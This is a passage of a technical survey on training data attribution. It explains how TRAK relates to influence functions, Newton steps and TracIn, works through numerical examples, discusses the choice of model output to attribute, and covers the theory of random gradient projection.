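The influence function leads to nearly the same formula without a Newton step. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-f})$ has the first derivative $-(1-p)$ and the second derivative $p(1-p)$ with respect to $f$. With projected gradients, the Gauss–Newton matrix is therefore $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, or $\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$. This is also the exact Hessian of the projected regression, because a linear model has no curvature of its own. Substituting it into the influence function gives

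$$\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

which is the Newton formula without its denominator. Working with projected gradients amounts to letting the parameters move only along $k$ random directions.

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes TRAK as the influence function of a linearized, randomly projected model. TRAK equals that influence function up to a constant factor if every training example has the same weight $p_i(1-p_i)$. Otherwise, TRAK combines the gradient of the logistic loss with the curvature of a squared loss, whose second derivative is the same for every example.

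The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ cannot have negative eigenvalues, because $v^\top\Phi^\top\Phi v = \|\Phi v\|^2 \ge 0$ for any vector $v$. The full Hessian of a deep network can have them. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports that an iterative solver applied to the raw Hessian for about 600 million parameters in vision-language models repeatedly encountered negative curvature and returned unstable influence scores.

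The Gauss–Newton matrix is not necessarily more accurate than the Hessian, however, because the network curvature it discards, which can be positive or negative, may contain useful information. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and small enough that the whole Hessian could be inverted. They measured how far the LDS fell as they replaced the Hessian with successively coarser approximations. Moving from the Hessian to the Gauss–Newton matrix caused about 72% of the total drop after 10 passes through the data, but only 5% after 1,000 passes. This fits the algebra, because the discarded term is multiplied by the slope of the loss, which approaches zero as the network fits its examples. The Gauss–Newton matrix is thus a better substitute late in training, when TRAK normally takes its gradients,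 although the experiment covers only small fully connected networks.

### A worked example

Consider a regression with two parameters and six training examples. Two examples have the gradient $(1,0)$, two have $(0,1)$ and two have $(-1,-1)$. Every bias is $\ln 4$, so at $\theta=0$ every example has $p_i=0.8$ and a residual of 0.2. The six gradients add up to zero, which makes $\theta=0$ the optimum. The query's gradient is $(1,0)$, so its output changes exactly as the first parameter does. No projection is needed in two dimensions, and the two matrices are

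$$\Phi^\top\Phi = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&-\tfrac16\\-\tfrac16&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

For an example with gradient $(1,0)$, TRAK's score is $\tfrac13\cdot 0.2 = 0.067$. The weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ all equal 0.16, so including them divides the score by 0.16, giving 0.417. Each leverage is $0.16\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}/0.16=\tfrac13$, and dividing 0.417 by $1-\tfrac13$ gives the full Newton estimate of 0.625. The table compares these estimates with an exact refit after removing one copy of each gradient. Each value is the query's output in the full model minus its output in the reduced model.

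| Gradient of the removed example | Exact refit | Full Newton formula | Without leverage | TRAK | Gradient product times $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.417 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| $(0,1)$ | −0.299 | −0.3125 | −0.208 | −0.033 | 0 |
| $(-1,-1)$ | −0.299 | −0.3125 | −0.208 | −0.033 | −0.2 |

The full Newton formula is within 5% of the exact answer. TRAK's scores are about nine times too small, but their signs, order and proportions are right. That is enough for a high LDS, but not for predicting the size of a change.

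The gradient product gives the example with gradient $(0,1)$ no influence, because that gradient is perpendicular to the query's. Yet removing the example raises the query's output by 0.299. With one fewer example pushing it up, the second parameter falls. This raises the outputs of the two $(-1,-1)$ examples, so they push the first parameter down less strongly, and it rises. The inverse matrix captures this indirect effect through its negative off-diagonal entries. In whitened coordinates, the three kinds of gradient have equal length and lie 120 degrees apart, which reflects their symmetrical roles in the regression.

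The example also shows a limit of adding up scores. If both copies of $(1,0)$ are removed, nothing pushes the first parameter up, and refitting lowers the query's output without bound. The two copies' full Newton scores add up to a change of only 1.25. One Newton step for the whole group gives 2.5, since it accounts for the curvature that the two copies supplied together. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) notes that group steps are rarely used at scale because each group needs a new inverse. TRAK's scores, like those of influence functions, need no new inverse for each group.

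### Gradient products and TracIn

The last column of the table represents a family of methods that compare gradients without an inverse matrix. Its best-known member is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It uses the same first-order effect as the neural tangent kernel, applied to the loss: a gradient step on training example $z_i$ lowers the query's loss by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z;\theta)^\top\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$. Recording this product at every step would be impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues sum it over saved checkpoints:

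$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i,z)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z;\theta_t).$$

A simpler method, Grad-Dot, uses only the final checkpoint. The paper *dattri* (2024), which describes a software library for data attribution, treats Grad-Dot as a special case of TracIn. The table's last column is Grad-Dot with the model output instead of the query's loss.

TracIn estimates a different quantity from leave-one-out influence. In its idealized form, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss between the start and end of training. Two copies of an image therefore both receive credit for what the model learned from them. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage over leave-one-out influence, which can be close to zero for each copy. But TracIn credits an example for the steps taken on it and doesn't account for whether other examples would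 have made up for its absence, which is a drawback for predicting the effect of retraining.

The method has worked well for finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every image by its TracIn score on itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions (all methods used only the last layer). But this test compares each example with itself, so a method can do well by finding unusual examples, and the result gives little evidence of how well it measures one example's effect on the output for another.

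Gradient products also overestimate the influence of outliers with very large gradients, as shown in earlier work cited by *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). If a training gradient becomes ten times longer, its product with any query grows tenfold and its product with itself grows a hundredfold. TRAK's inverse matrix limits this growth because a long gradient also adds to $\Phi^\top\Phi$. The whitened similarity of a training example with itself, $\phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$, cannot exceed 1.

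Removing the inverse matrix lowers the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056, which is strong evidence, at least on CIFAR-2, against using plain gradient products to predict the effects of retraining. The result can differ when the target is something other than retraining. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) studied how well attribution methods approximate the effect of training a finished model further. Methods without curvature sometimes approximated this effect closely, but the approximation worsened as the further training continued. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate.

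### When the dropped terms matter

In the worked example, every training example had the same confidence and leverage, so dropping both terms only changed the scale of the scores. When confidence varies, dropping them can also change the order of the examples. Suppose there are eight training examples. Four have a confidence of 0.5, two with gradient $(1,0)$ and two with $(-1,0)$. The other four have a confidence of 0.99, two with gradient $(0,1)$ and two with $(0,-1)$. The query's gradient is $(1,3)$.

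| Gradient of the removed example | Confidence | Exact refit | Full Newton formula | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.125 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.99 | 1.050 | 1.010 | 0.0075 |

TRAK ranks these two examples in the wrong order. The example with a confidence of 0.99 has a residual of only 0.01, so it pushes the parameters weakly, but the curvature in its direction is also very small, so a weak push moves them a long way. In the full formula, these two effects nearly cancel. TRAK keeps the residual but drops the curvature, so it greatly underestimates the influence of examples that the model fits well.

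It is therefore surprising that restoring the weights lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2. This may be because a trained network's predictions are nearly certain for most of its training examples, which gives those examples weights close to zero. Inverting $\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$ would then greatly amplify the directions that only those examples occupy, including any errors from linearization and projection. If so, dropping the weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it against examples with near-certain predictions, and the better choice may depend on the model.

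The leverage correction matters when a few examples supply most of the curvature in some direction, or when the regression has nearly as many parameters as examples. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) studied the correction by training logistic regressions on fixed features from images, text and audio. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the results with sums of influence scores. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the changes, while dividing each score by $1-h_i$ brought the predictions close to the true values. The correction made little difference when there were many more examples than features. On 1,800 images with 2,048 features each, ordinary influence functions were accurate only under strong regularization, which adds curvature that remains after an example is removed.

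Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabeled copy of a test image, such as a car labeled as a truck, to the training set. Influence functions underestimated how much removing the copy would change the model's output on that image, and the corrected scores were much closer to the actual change. Someone relying on the size of the uncorrected score to find poisoned data could miss such an example.

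For other losses, the residual $1-p_i$ becomes $-\ell'(f)$ and the weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ becomes $\ell''(f)$. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the residual is $y-f$ and every weight is 1, so dropping $R$ has no effect. If the model is linear, restoring the denominator makes the leave-one-out estimate exact. A Poisson loss, which suits counts, can have very unequal weights. If the predicted count is $e^f$, the weight equals that count, so an example with a prediction of 100 contributes a hundred times as much curvature as one with the same gradient and a prediction of 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that including the omitted terms may improve the scores outside classification, but they tested the omissions only on a classifier.

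## Choosing which model output to attribute

TRAK users have to choose the model output $f$, and different choices give different scores. The network maps the parameters to $f$, and a function $\ell$ maps $f$ to the training loss, so $L(z_i;\theta)=\ell(f(z_i;\theta))$. TRAK replaces the first map with a linear approximation and handles the second in the regression.

Park and colleagues recommend linearizing as much as possible, "but not too much", and describe two extremes. At one extreme, $f$ is the example itself and does not depend on the parameters. Nothing is linearized, $\ell$ contains the whole network, and the Newton step has to handle all its curvature. This is essentially the influence function with the full Hessian.

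The other extreme is to set $f=L$. This arguably linearizes too much, because the loss is a strongly curved function of the network's output. With this choice, $\ell(f)=f$ has zero second derivative, so the curvature matrix in the derivation is also zero. Once an example is removed, the linearized training loss generally falls without bound in some direction, so the regression has no solution. TRAK's shortened formula still returns scores only because it drops the weights $\ell''$.

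### The log-odds of the correct class

For a classifier with $c$ classes, Park and colleagues choose an output between these extremes. The network computes one number per class, the logits $s_1,\dots,s_c$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $y$ is the correct class and $p$ its probability, the output is the log-odds

$$f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}=s_y-\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s_j}.$$

It follows that $e^{-f}=(1-p)/p$ and $1+e^{-f}=1/p$. The cross-entropy loss is therefore

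$$L=-\log p=\log\left(1+e^{-f}\right),$$

which is the logistic loss of an example with the label 1. A problem with any number of classes thus becomes a single logistic regression in which every label is 1. The alternative that Park and colleagues mention is to split the task into $c^2$ two-class problems, or a million for ImageNet. Their reduction needs a label for the query as well, but this can be any class of interest, including one that the model chose wrongly.

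The identity is exact, but the sum over the wrong classes is a curved function of the logits, and linearizing $f$ drops that curvature. The linear model therefore leaves out some of the effects of probability moving from one wrong class to another. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so this error does not arise.

### Confident predictions

The chain rule connects the gradients of the two outputs:

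$$\nabla_\theta f=-\frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta L .$$

The gradients of the log-odds and the loss lie along the same line but differ in length. The log-odds gradient is twice as long as the loss gradient at $p=0.5$ and 100 times as long at $p=0.99$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same comparison for each token, the word or word fragment that a language model predicts at one step. The log-odds gradient with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and $\sqrt2$ however confident the model is. The loss gradient shrinks towards zero as confidence rises, which can suppress useful information from well-predicted tokens.

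TRAK's formula multiplies each training gradient by $1-p_i$, which restores the length of the loss gradient, so well-fitted examples do not have long gradients in the final scores. Changing the output also rescales the query's gradient, but this scales its scores for all training examples by the same factor. For a single model, the choice between the loss and the log-odds therefore affects the ranking only through the inverted matrix (apart from a reversed sign, since a helpful example lowers the loss). That matrix is $\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ for the log-odds. Using the loss instead weights each term by $(1-p_i)^2$, whereas the full derivation calls for $p_i(1-p_i)$.

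The earlier example, with four training examples at a confidence of 0.5 and four at 0.99, shows how much these weights can matter. The table gives every estimate as a change in the query's log-odds, without the leverage correction.

| Method | Removing $(1,0)$, confidence 0.5 | Removing $(0,1)$, confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact refit | 0.693 | 1.050 |
| Weights $p(1-p)$, from the derivation | 0.500 | 0.758 |
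| Equal weights, TRAK with log-odds | 0.125 | 0.0075 |
| Weights $(1-p)^2$, TRAK with the loss | 0.500 | 75 |

For the confident example, the log-odds version gives a score 140 times too small, and the loss version gives a score about 70 times too large. The second error is likely to be more harmful when scores are added up, because one huge score can determine how the sums rank. The effects should be milder in real networks, since confident and uncertain examples usually share many gradient directions and a ridge term limits how much the inverse can amplify any one direction.

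Confident predictions also cause rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17, and in half precision this happens at about 8. Computing $\log(p/(1-p))$ from the rounded probability then divides by zero. The TRAK library avoids this by computing $f$ from the logits, as in the second expression above. However, it computes the residual as 1 minus the softmax probability, so an example whose probability has rounded to 1 gets a residual of exactly zero.

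### The rule for other losses

The same construction works for any training loss that is convex in the chosen output $f$, if $-\partial L/\partial f$ replaces the residual $1-p_i$ on the diagonal of $Q$. Park and colleagues print this derivative without the minus sign, which would reverse the sign of every score. To apply the library to a new task, a user writes one function for $f$ and another for this derivative. The TRAK tutorial suggests automatic differentiation when the derivative is hard to work out by hand. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) explains that, for image generators, changing only the output function turns TRAK into D-TRAK.

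Accuracy is an obvious quantity to attribute but cannot serve as $f$, because it jumps between right and wrong and has a gradient of zero everywhere else. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, gets around this with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow a grammatical rule. The margin $m$ is positive when the model prefers the grammatical sentence. The study attributes a logistic loss on the margin, whose gradient is

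$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_\theta m .$$

The fraction has the same form as $1-p$, so pairs on which the model's preference is weak or wrong count most.

### Image-text models

CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions. Within a batch of training pairs, let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. Training solves two classification problems for each pair, namely finding the right caption for the image and the right image for the caption. If the probabilities of the right answers are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the loss is $-\log p_1-\log p_2$. Park and colleagues add up the two log-odds to get the output

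$$f_i=-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{S_{ij}-S_{ii}}-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{S_{ji}-S_{ii}} .$$

Their printed formula also includes $j=i$ in both sums, which would make $f$ the negative of the loss, the choice they advise against. The library sums over 300 randomly chosen pairs, which seldom include the pair under study when the dataset is large.

Park and colleagues state that this output again reduces the problem to logistic regression, but the reduction is only approximate. If both log-odds are 0, then $f=0$ and the loss is 1.39. If the log-odds are instead 4 and −4, $f$ is still 0 but the loss is 4.04. So the loss is not a function of $f$, and no exact $Q$ exists. The library uses 1 minus the average of the two probabilities. This gives the right direction for the loss gradient when the two probabilities are equal or the two log-odds have the same gradient, but not in general.

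### Language models

A language model makes a classification at each predicted token, with the whole vocabulary as the classes. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the language model mT5-small on short passages in which they hid the name of a person, place or thing. Their output is the sum over the hidden tokens,

$$f=\sum_t\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the correct token at position $t$.

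This sum of log-odds has the same flaw as CLIP's, and the flaw can grow with the number of tokens. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, 99 of them predicted with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.01. The loss weights the gradient of each token's log-odds by $1-p_t$, so the surprising token has as much weight as the other 99 together. In the sum of log-odds, every token has the same weight, so the surprising one has only 1% of the total. Multiplying the sum by 1 minus the average probability can't restore the original weights, because it scales every token equally.

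*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared per-token residuals with a single averaged residual per passage by ranking text passages for each of a set of facts. The mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, was 0.122 with per-token residuals and 0.001 with averaged ones. Retrieving a statement of a fact differs from predicting the effect of retraining, but the drop is so large that per-token residuals seem the safer choice for long texts.

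The same study compared three output functions, each with a residual for every token.

| Output | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| Log-odds | 0.293 | 0.87% |
| Logit of the correct token | 0.288 | 0.71% |

The last column gives the average effect of one training step on a passage from the ten ranked highest. The near tie between the loss and the log-odds is expected, because the two versions differ very little by construction. Multiplying a token's log-odds gradient by its residual gives the loss gradient, apart from the sign. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer either output in TRAK's original formula, which builds its matrix from gradients without residuals. The correct token's logit, which omits the competing tokens, did slightly worse.

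For classifiers, Park and colleagues did not compare different outputs either. The ablations in their Appendix E remove parts of the formula, such as the residual, or change the gradients. Using only the last layer's features, for example, lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.516 to 0.198. Every ablation uses the log-odds as $f$, and they justify that choice with earlier work on datamodels.

### Which outputs are nearly linear in the data

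That earlier work includes a theoretical paper by Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, which treats a trained model's output as a function of which training examples are present. They include each example at random and split the output into a constant, one term per example, one per pair, and so on. The terms are uncorrelated, so the error of the best linear datamodel is exactly the combined size of the terms that involve two or more examples.

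The argument for using the log-odds starts from a threshold. Suppose that the model classifies a query correctly if it has seen enough closely related images, and that the probability of the correct class is an S-shaped function of the number of those images in the training set. Taking the log-odds turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. For example, there might be 20 related images, each adding 1 to log-odds that start at −10.

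| Output | Effect of removing one image | Ten times that effect | Effect of removing ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Probability | −0.00008 | −0.0008 | −0.50 |
| Loss | +0.00008 | +0.0008 | +0.69 |

Adding up individual effects is exact for the log-odds and wrong by a factor of several hundred for the other two. This shows why an output that does not level off can be easier to predict, but the example assumes the S-shape, so it gives no evidence that real networks behave this way. Ilyas and colleagues had also used the correct logit minus the largest other logit, which differs from the log-odds by at most $\log(c-1)$ for $c$ classes, or 2.2 for ten.

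Saunshi and colleagues also bound the error of the best linear fit without training a datamodel. They compare the outputs of models trained on two overlapping random subsets, where $\rho$ is the probability that an example's inclusion is copied from one subset to the other instead of redrawn. If $\bar h(\rho)$ is the average product of the two outputs divided by the average squared output, then

$$\frac{\text{squared error of the best linear fit}}{\text{average squared output}}\le\frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

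They estimated the fraction on the left for 1,000 test examples, using a margin like that of Ilyas and colleagues. It was below 0.1 for almost half of them, and the fit was worst near the decision boundary. But the average squared output includes the square of the mean, so a query with a consistently large margin can pass this test even if the small changes in its output, which attribution has to predict, are far from linear. This may explain part of the difference between confident and borderline examples.

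### Scoring one output and measuring another

The output used to compute scores can differ from the one measured after retraining. For CLIP, Park and colleagues score training pairs with the summed log-odds but measure the drop in similarity between an image and its caption. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses one set of sentence pairs to compute scores and a separate set to measure the effect of removing text. *MAGIC* computes the LDS for the loss on each test example, whereas Park and colleagues use the log-odds.

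For a classifier, that last difference matters little when the evaluator trains one model per subset. The loss always falls as the log-odds rise, so the two outputs rank the subsets in opposite orders, and the same scores get the same LDS on both after a change of sign. The LDS can differ when the evaluator averages several models per subset. Suppose two models trained on subset A both have log-odds of 4, while two trained on subset B have 10 and 0. Subset B has the higher average log-odds (5 against 4) but also the higher average loss (0.35 against 0.02).

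To turn estimated parameters into a predicted output, influence functions use the output's gradient, but one can also evaluate the output at the new parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins did the latter for most of their logistic regressions and saw very little difference from using the gradient. That result may not hold for deep networks, where the output is a more strongly curved function of the parameters.

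The network's architecture can also affect the measured output. BERT applies a tanh function, which limits values to between −1 and 1, just before the classification layer. Park and colleagues removed this function before fine-tuning BERT on QNLI, which kept the outputs from leveling off and raised the LDS. They note that TRAK can also score models that keep the function, and that they removed it only to improve the evaluation.

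## Projecting gradients at random and choosing the dimension

The regression behind TRAK has one input for every parameter of the network, so the method's second step shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix $P$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns:

$$\phi_i = P^\top g_i .$$

Each of the $k$ entries of $\phi_i$ is a random weighted sum of all $d$ slopes. The weights are either normally distributed or ±1 with equal probability. They do not depend on the data, and the same weights apply to the training examples and the query. Park and colleagues used $k=4{,}000$ for CIFAR-2 and QNLI, 15,000 for ImageNet and 20,000 for CIFAR-10.

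A larger $k$ takes more memory and computation. With 50,000 training examples and $k=20{,}000$, the matrix $\Phi$ has a billion entries, and the time to invert $\Phi^\top\Phi$ grows with the cube of $k$. A larger $k$ also sometimes makes the scores worse, so the best $k$ is not always the largest that the hardware allows.

### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma preserves

The usual justification for random projection is a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. For any $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, there is a linear map $A$ into $k$ dimensions that changes no squared distance by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$:

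$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2 \le \|Ax-Ay\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

The number of dimensions has to be of the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$. A suitable map is easy to find, because a random matrix such as $P^\top/\sqrt{k}$ works with high probability. One common version of the lemma requires

$$k \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

For 50,000 points and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives about 9,300 dimensions. Doubling the number of points adds only about 600, while halving $\varepsilon$ nearly quadruples the total. The result does not depend on the original dimension $d$, so the same $k$ works for networks with a million or a billion parameters.

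No other map can do much better in general. Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that for nearly all useful values of $\varepsilon$, some sets of $n$ points need on the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, even if the map is nonlinear. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2026) describes a substantial improvement for very small $\varepsilon$, but in that range the classical bound is already close to $n$.

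TRAK needs inner products rather than distances, but inner products can be written in terms of distances using the identity $4\,g^\top g' = \|g+g'\|^2 - \|g-g'\|^2$. Since $g+g'$ is the difference between $g$ and $-g'$, the lemma also has to cover the negatives of the gradients. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) notes that adding them increases the required dimension only slightly.

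The error in a projected inner product depends on the lengths of the gradients, not on the size of the inner product. For two perpendicular gradients of length 1, the projected inner product (divided by $k$ to correct the scale) has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 for $k=4{,}000$. A true inner product of 0.5 is still easy to detect after projection, but one of 0.001 is too small to distinguish from the error.

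### The gradient-flow argument

Park and colleagues argue that preserving inner products is enough, because training depends on the gradients only through them. As the learning rate approaches zero, the changes that the tangent kernel describes for single gradient steps become continuous, and the output on an example $z$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(z)}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial f(z_i)}\; g_i^\top g(z).$$

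Writing this equation for each training example gives $n$ equations for the $n$ training outputs, and one more gives the output on the query. The gradients appear in these equations only through their inner products, which are constant in the linear model. A linear model trained on projected gradients starts from the same outputs and has nearly the same inner products, so its outputs should change in nearly the same way.

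How accurate the inner products must be for the argument to hold depends on how long training lasts. Let $K$ be the $n$-by-$n$ matrix of inner products between training gradients. For a squared loss, the errors on the training examples after time $t$ are $e^{-Kt}$ times the initial errors. Changing $K$ by $\varepsilon$ can change this factor by as much as $t\varepsilon$. Attribution concerns the end of training, when $t$ is large, and in the limit the query's output depends on $K^{-1}$. Small errors in the inner products can change that inverse a lot.

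### Why an inverse needs more dimensions

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual justification for random projection, which relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Attribution scores contain an inverse matrix, and the lemma does not control how projection affects an inverse.

An example with three gradients shows the problem. Suppose each gradient has length 1 and every pair has an inner product of −0.49. The gradients nearly cancel, and their sum has a squared length of only 0.06. Suppose projection preserves the lengths but changes each inner product to −0.495. The squared distance between each pair rises from 2.98 to 2.99, well within the lemma's tolerance, but the squared length of the sum falls by half, to 0.03. The corresponding eigenvalue of $K$ falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and its inverse rises from 50 to 100.

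A random projection would usually preserve the length of this one sum too, since the sum is one more vector. However, the inverse depends on every weighted combination of the gradients, and there are infinitely many. If the gradients span $r$ dimensions, preserving the lengths of all these combinations requires projecting to on the order of $r/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions instead of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$.

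Hu and colleagues make this precise by comparing similarities before and after projection. Let $F$ be the curvature matrix before projection, which for TRAK's formula is $\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$, and let $r$ be its rank. The similarity of two gradients is $g^\top F^+ g'$, where the pseudoinverse $F^+$ inverts $F$ on the span of the training gradients and maps orthogonal directions to zero. Without a ridge term, projection preserves this similarity for all pairs of gradients in the span if and only if it maps no nonzero vector in the span to zero, which requires $k\ge r$.

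If $k$ is smaller than $r$, the projection maps the $r$-dimensional span into fewer dimensions, so it sends some nonzero gradient in the span to zero. That gradient's similarity with itself falls from a positive value to zero, which is an error of 100%. The projection therefore cannot guarantee that every score is correct to within 10%, or even 90%.

If $k$ is at least $r$, projecting with a normally distributed random matrix preserves the similarities exactly, with probability 1. The projection still distorts distances, but the projected curvature matrix comes from the same distorted gradients, so inverting it cancels the distortion. In one dimension, for example, projection multiplies both gradients by the same random number $a$ and the curvature by $a^2$, so $a$ cancels out of the score.

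In an overparameterized network, the gradients of different training examples are usually linearly independent, so $r$ is close to $n$. Exact projection would then take about 50,000 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 million for ImageNet, but Park and colleagues used 20,000 and 15,000, respectively. TRAK's scores therefore cannot all closely match the scores computed without projection, and something else must explain why they are useful.

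### The ridge term and the effective dimension

Adding a ridge term $\lambda$ changes the similarity to $g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g'$, which greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed. Where the curvature is much smaller than $\lambda$, their sum is close to $\lambda$, so errors in the curvature hardly matter. In the example with three gradients, a ridge term of 0.1 changes the two inverses from 50 and 100 to 8.3 and 9.1, so they differ by 9% instead of 100%.

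The effective dimension measures how many directions still matter. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_r$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of $F$, it is

$$d_\lambda = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}.$$

An eigenvalue far above $\lambda$ contributes almost 1 to the sum, one equal to $\lambda$ contributes ½, and one far below $\lambda$ contributes almost 0. The table shows these contributions for a matrix of rank 5.

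| Eigenvalue | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| **Effective dimension** | **4.40** | **2.50** | **1.51** |

Hu and colleagues prove that with a ridge term, $k$ only has to grow with the effective dimension. If $k$ is at least a constant times

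$$\frac{d_\lambda+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the projected and original similarities differ by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{g^\top F^+ g}\,\sqrt{g'^\top F^+ g'}$$

for all pairs of gradients in the span of the training gradients.

The proof first multiplies $F$ on both sides by $(F+\lambda I)^{-1/2}$. The resulting matrix has eigenvalues $\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$, which are all below 1 and add up to $d_\lambda$. A random projection preserves such a matrix to within $\varepsilon/2$ once $k$ is large enough compared with $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$. Undoing this multiplication shows that the curvature plus $\lambda$ changes by at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ in every direction, so its inverse also changes little. The proof does not require the curvature alone to be accurate in every direction, a stricter condition that would make $k$ depend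 on the rank $r$.

The guarantee is much weaker for gradients in flat directions, because the error bound uses similarities without the ridge term. If a gradient points along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, the bound on the relative error in its similarity with itself is $\varepsilon(1+\lambda/\mu)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the bound is about 10% for an eigenvalue of 100 and 20% for an eigenvalue of 1. For an eigenvalue of 0.01, it allows an error about ten times as large as the similarity itself.

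Hu and colleagues also show that the dependence on $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ cannot be improved in the worst case. They construct matrices with many eigenvalues equal to $\lambda$, for which a Gaussian projection with far fewer dimensions has an error of order $\varepsilon$ with constant probability. They also extend the theory to two-sided projections, which compress a layer's gradient as a matrix.

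They tested the predictions on a logistic regression and a small network, both trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2. Each model had only 5,000 training examples, so the curvature matrix had a rank of at most 5,000. Its eigenvalues fell so quickly that the effective dimension $d_\lambda$ was far below the rank for moderate ridge terms. They divided the error in each similarity by the two square roots in the bound and took the 95th percentile, which began to fall once $k$ reached roughly $d_\lambda$, as the theory predicts.

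### Leakage from unseen queries

The guarantees so far cover gradients in the span of the training gradients, but the gradient of a new query usually also has a component perpendicular to that span. Before projection, this component has no effect on the scores, with or without a ridge term. Random projection does not keep the component perpendicular to the training gradients, so it adds an error to the scores, which Hu and colleagues call leakage.

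In the simplest case, a single training example has the gradient $(1,0)$ and a query has the gradient $(0,1)$, so their true similarity is zero. Suppose the projection to one dimension multiplies the first coordinate by 0.8 and the second by 0.6, and adds the results. The projected gradients are then 0.8 and 0.6, and the projected similarity is $0.6\cdot 0.8/0.8^2=0.75$. The projection dimension equals the rank of the training gradients, so projection is exact for the training gradient, but the query still gets a nonzero score. A ridge term of 1 lowers this score to 0.29.

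Hu and colleagues prove that leakage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. For $q$ queries, if $k$ is at least a constant times $(r+\log(q/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, then the leakage for every query is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|\,\|g'_\perp\|\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}+\frac{2\mu_{\max}}{\lambda^2}\right),$$

where $g'_\perp$ is the perpendicular component of the query's gradient and $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Because $q$ appears inside a logarithm, extra queries add little to the required dimension.

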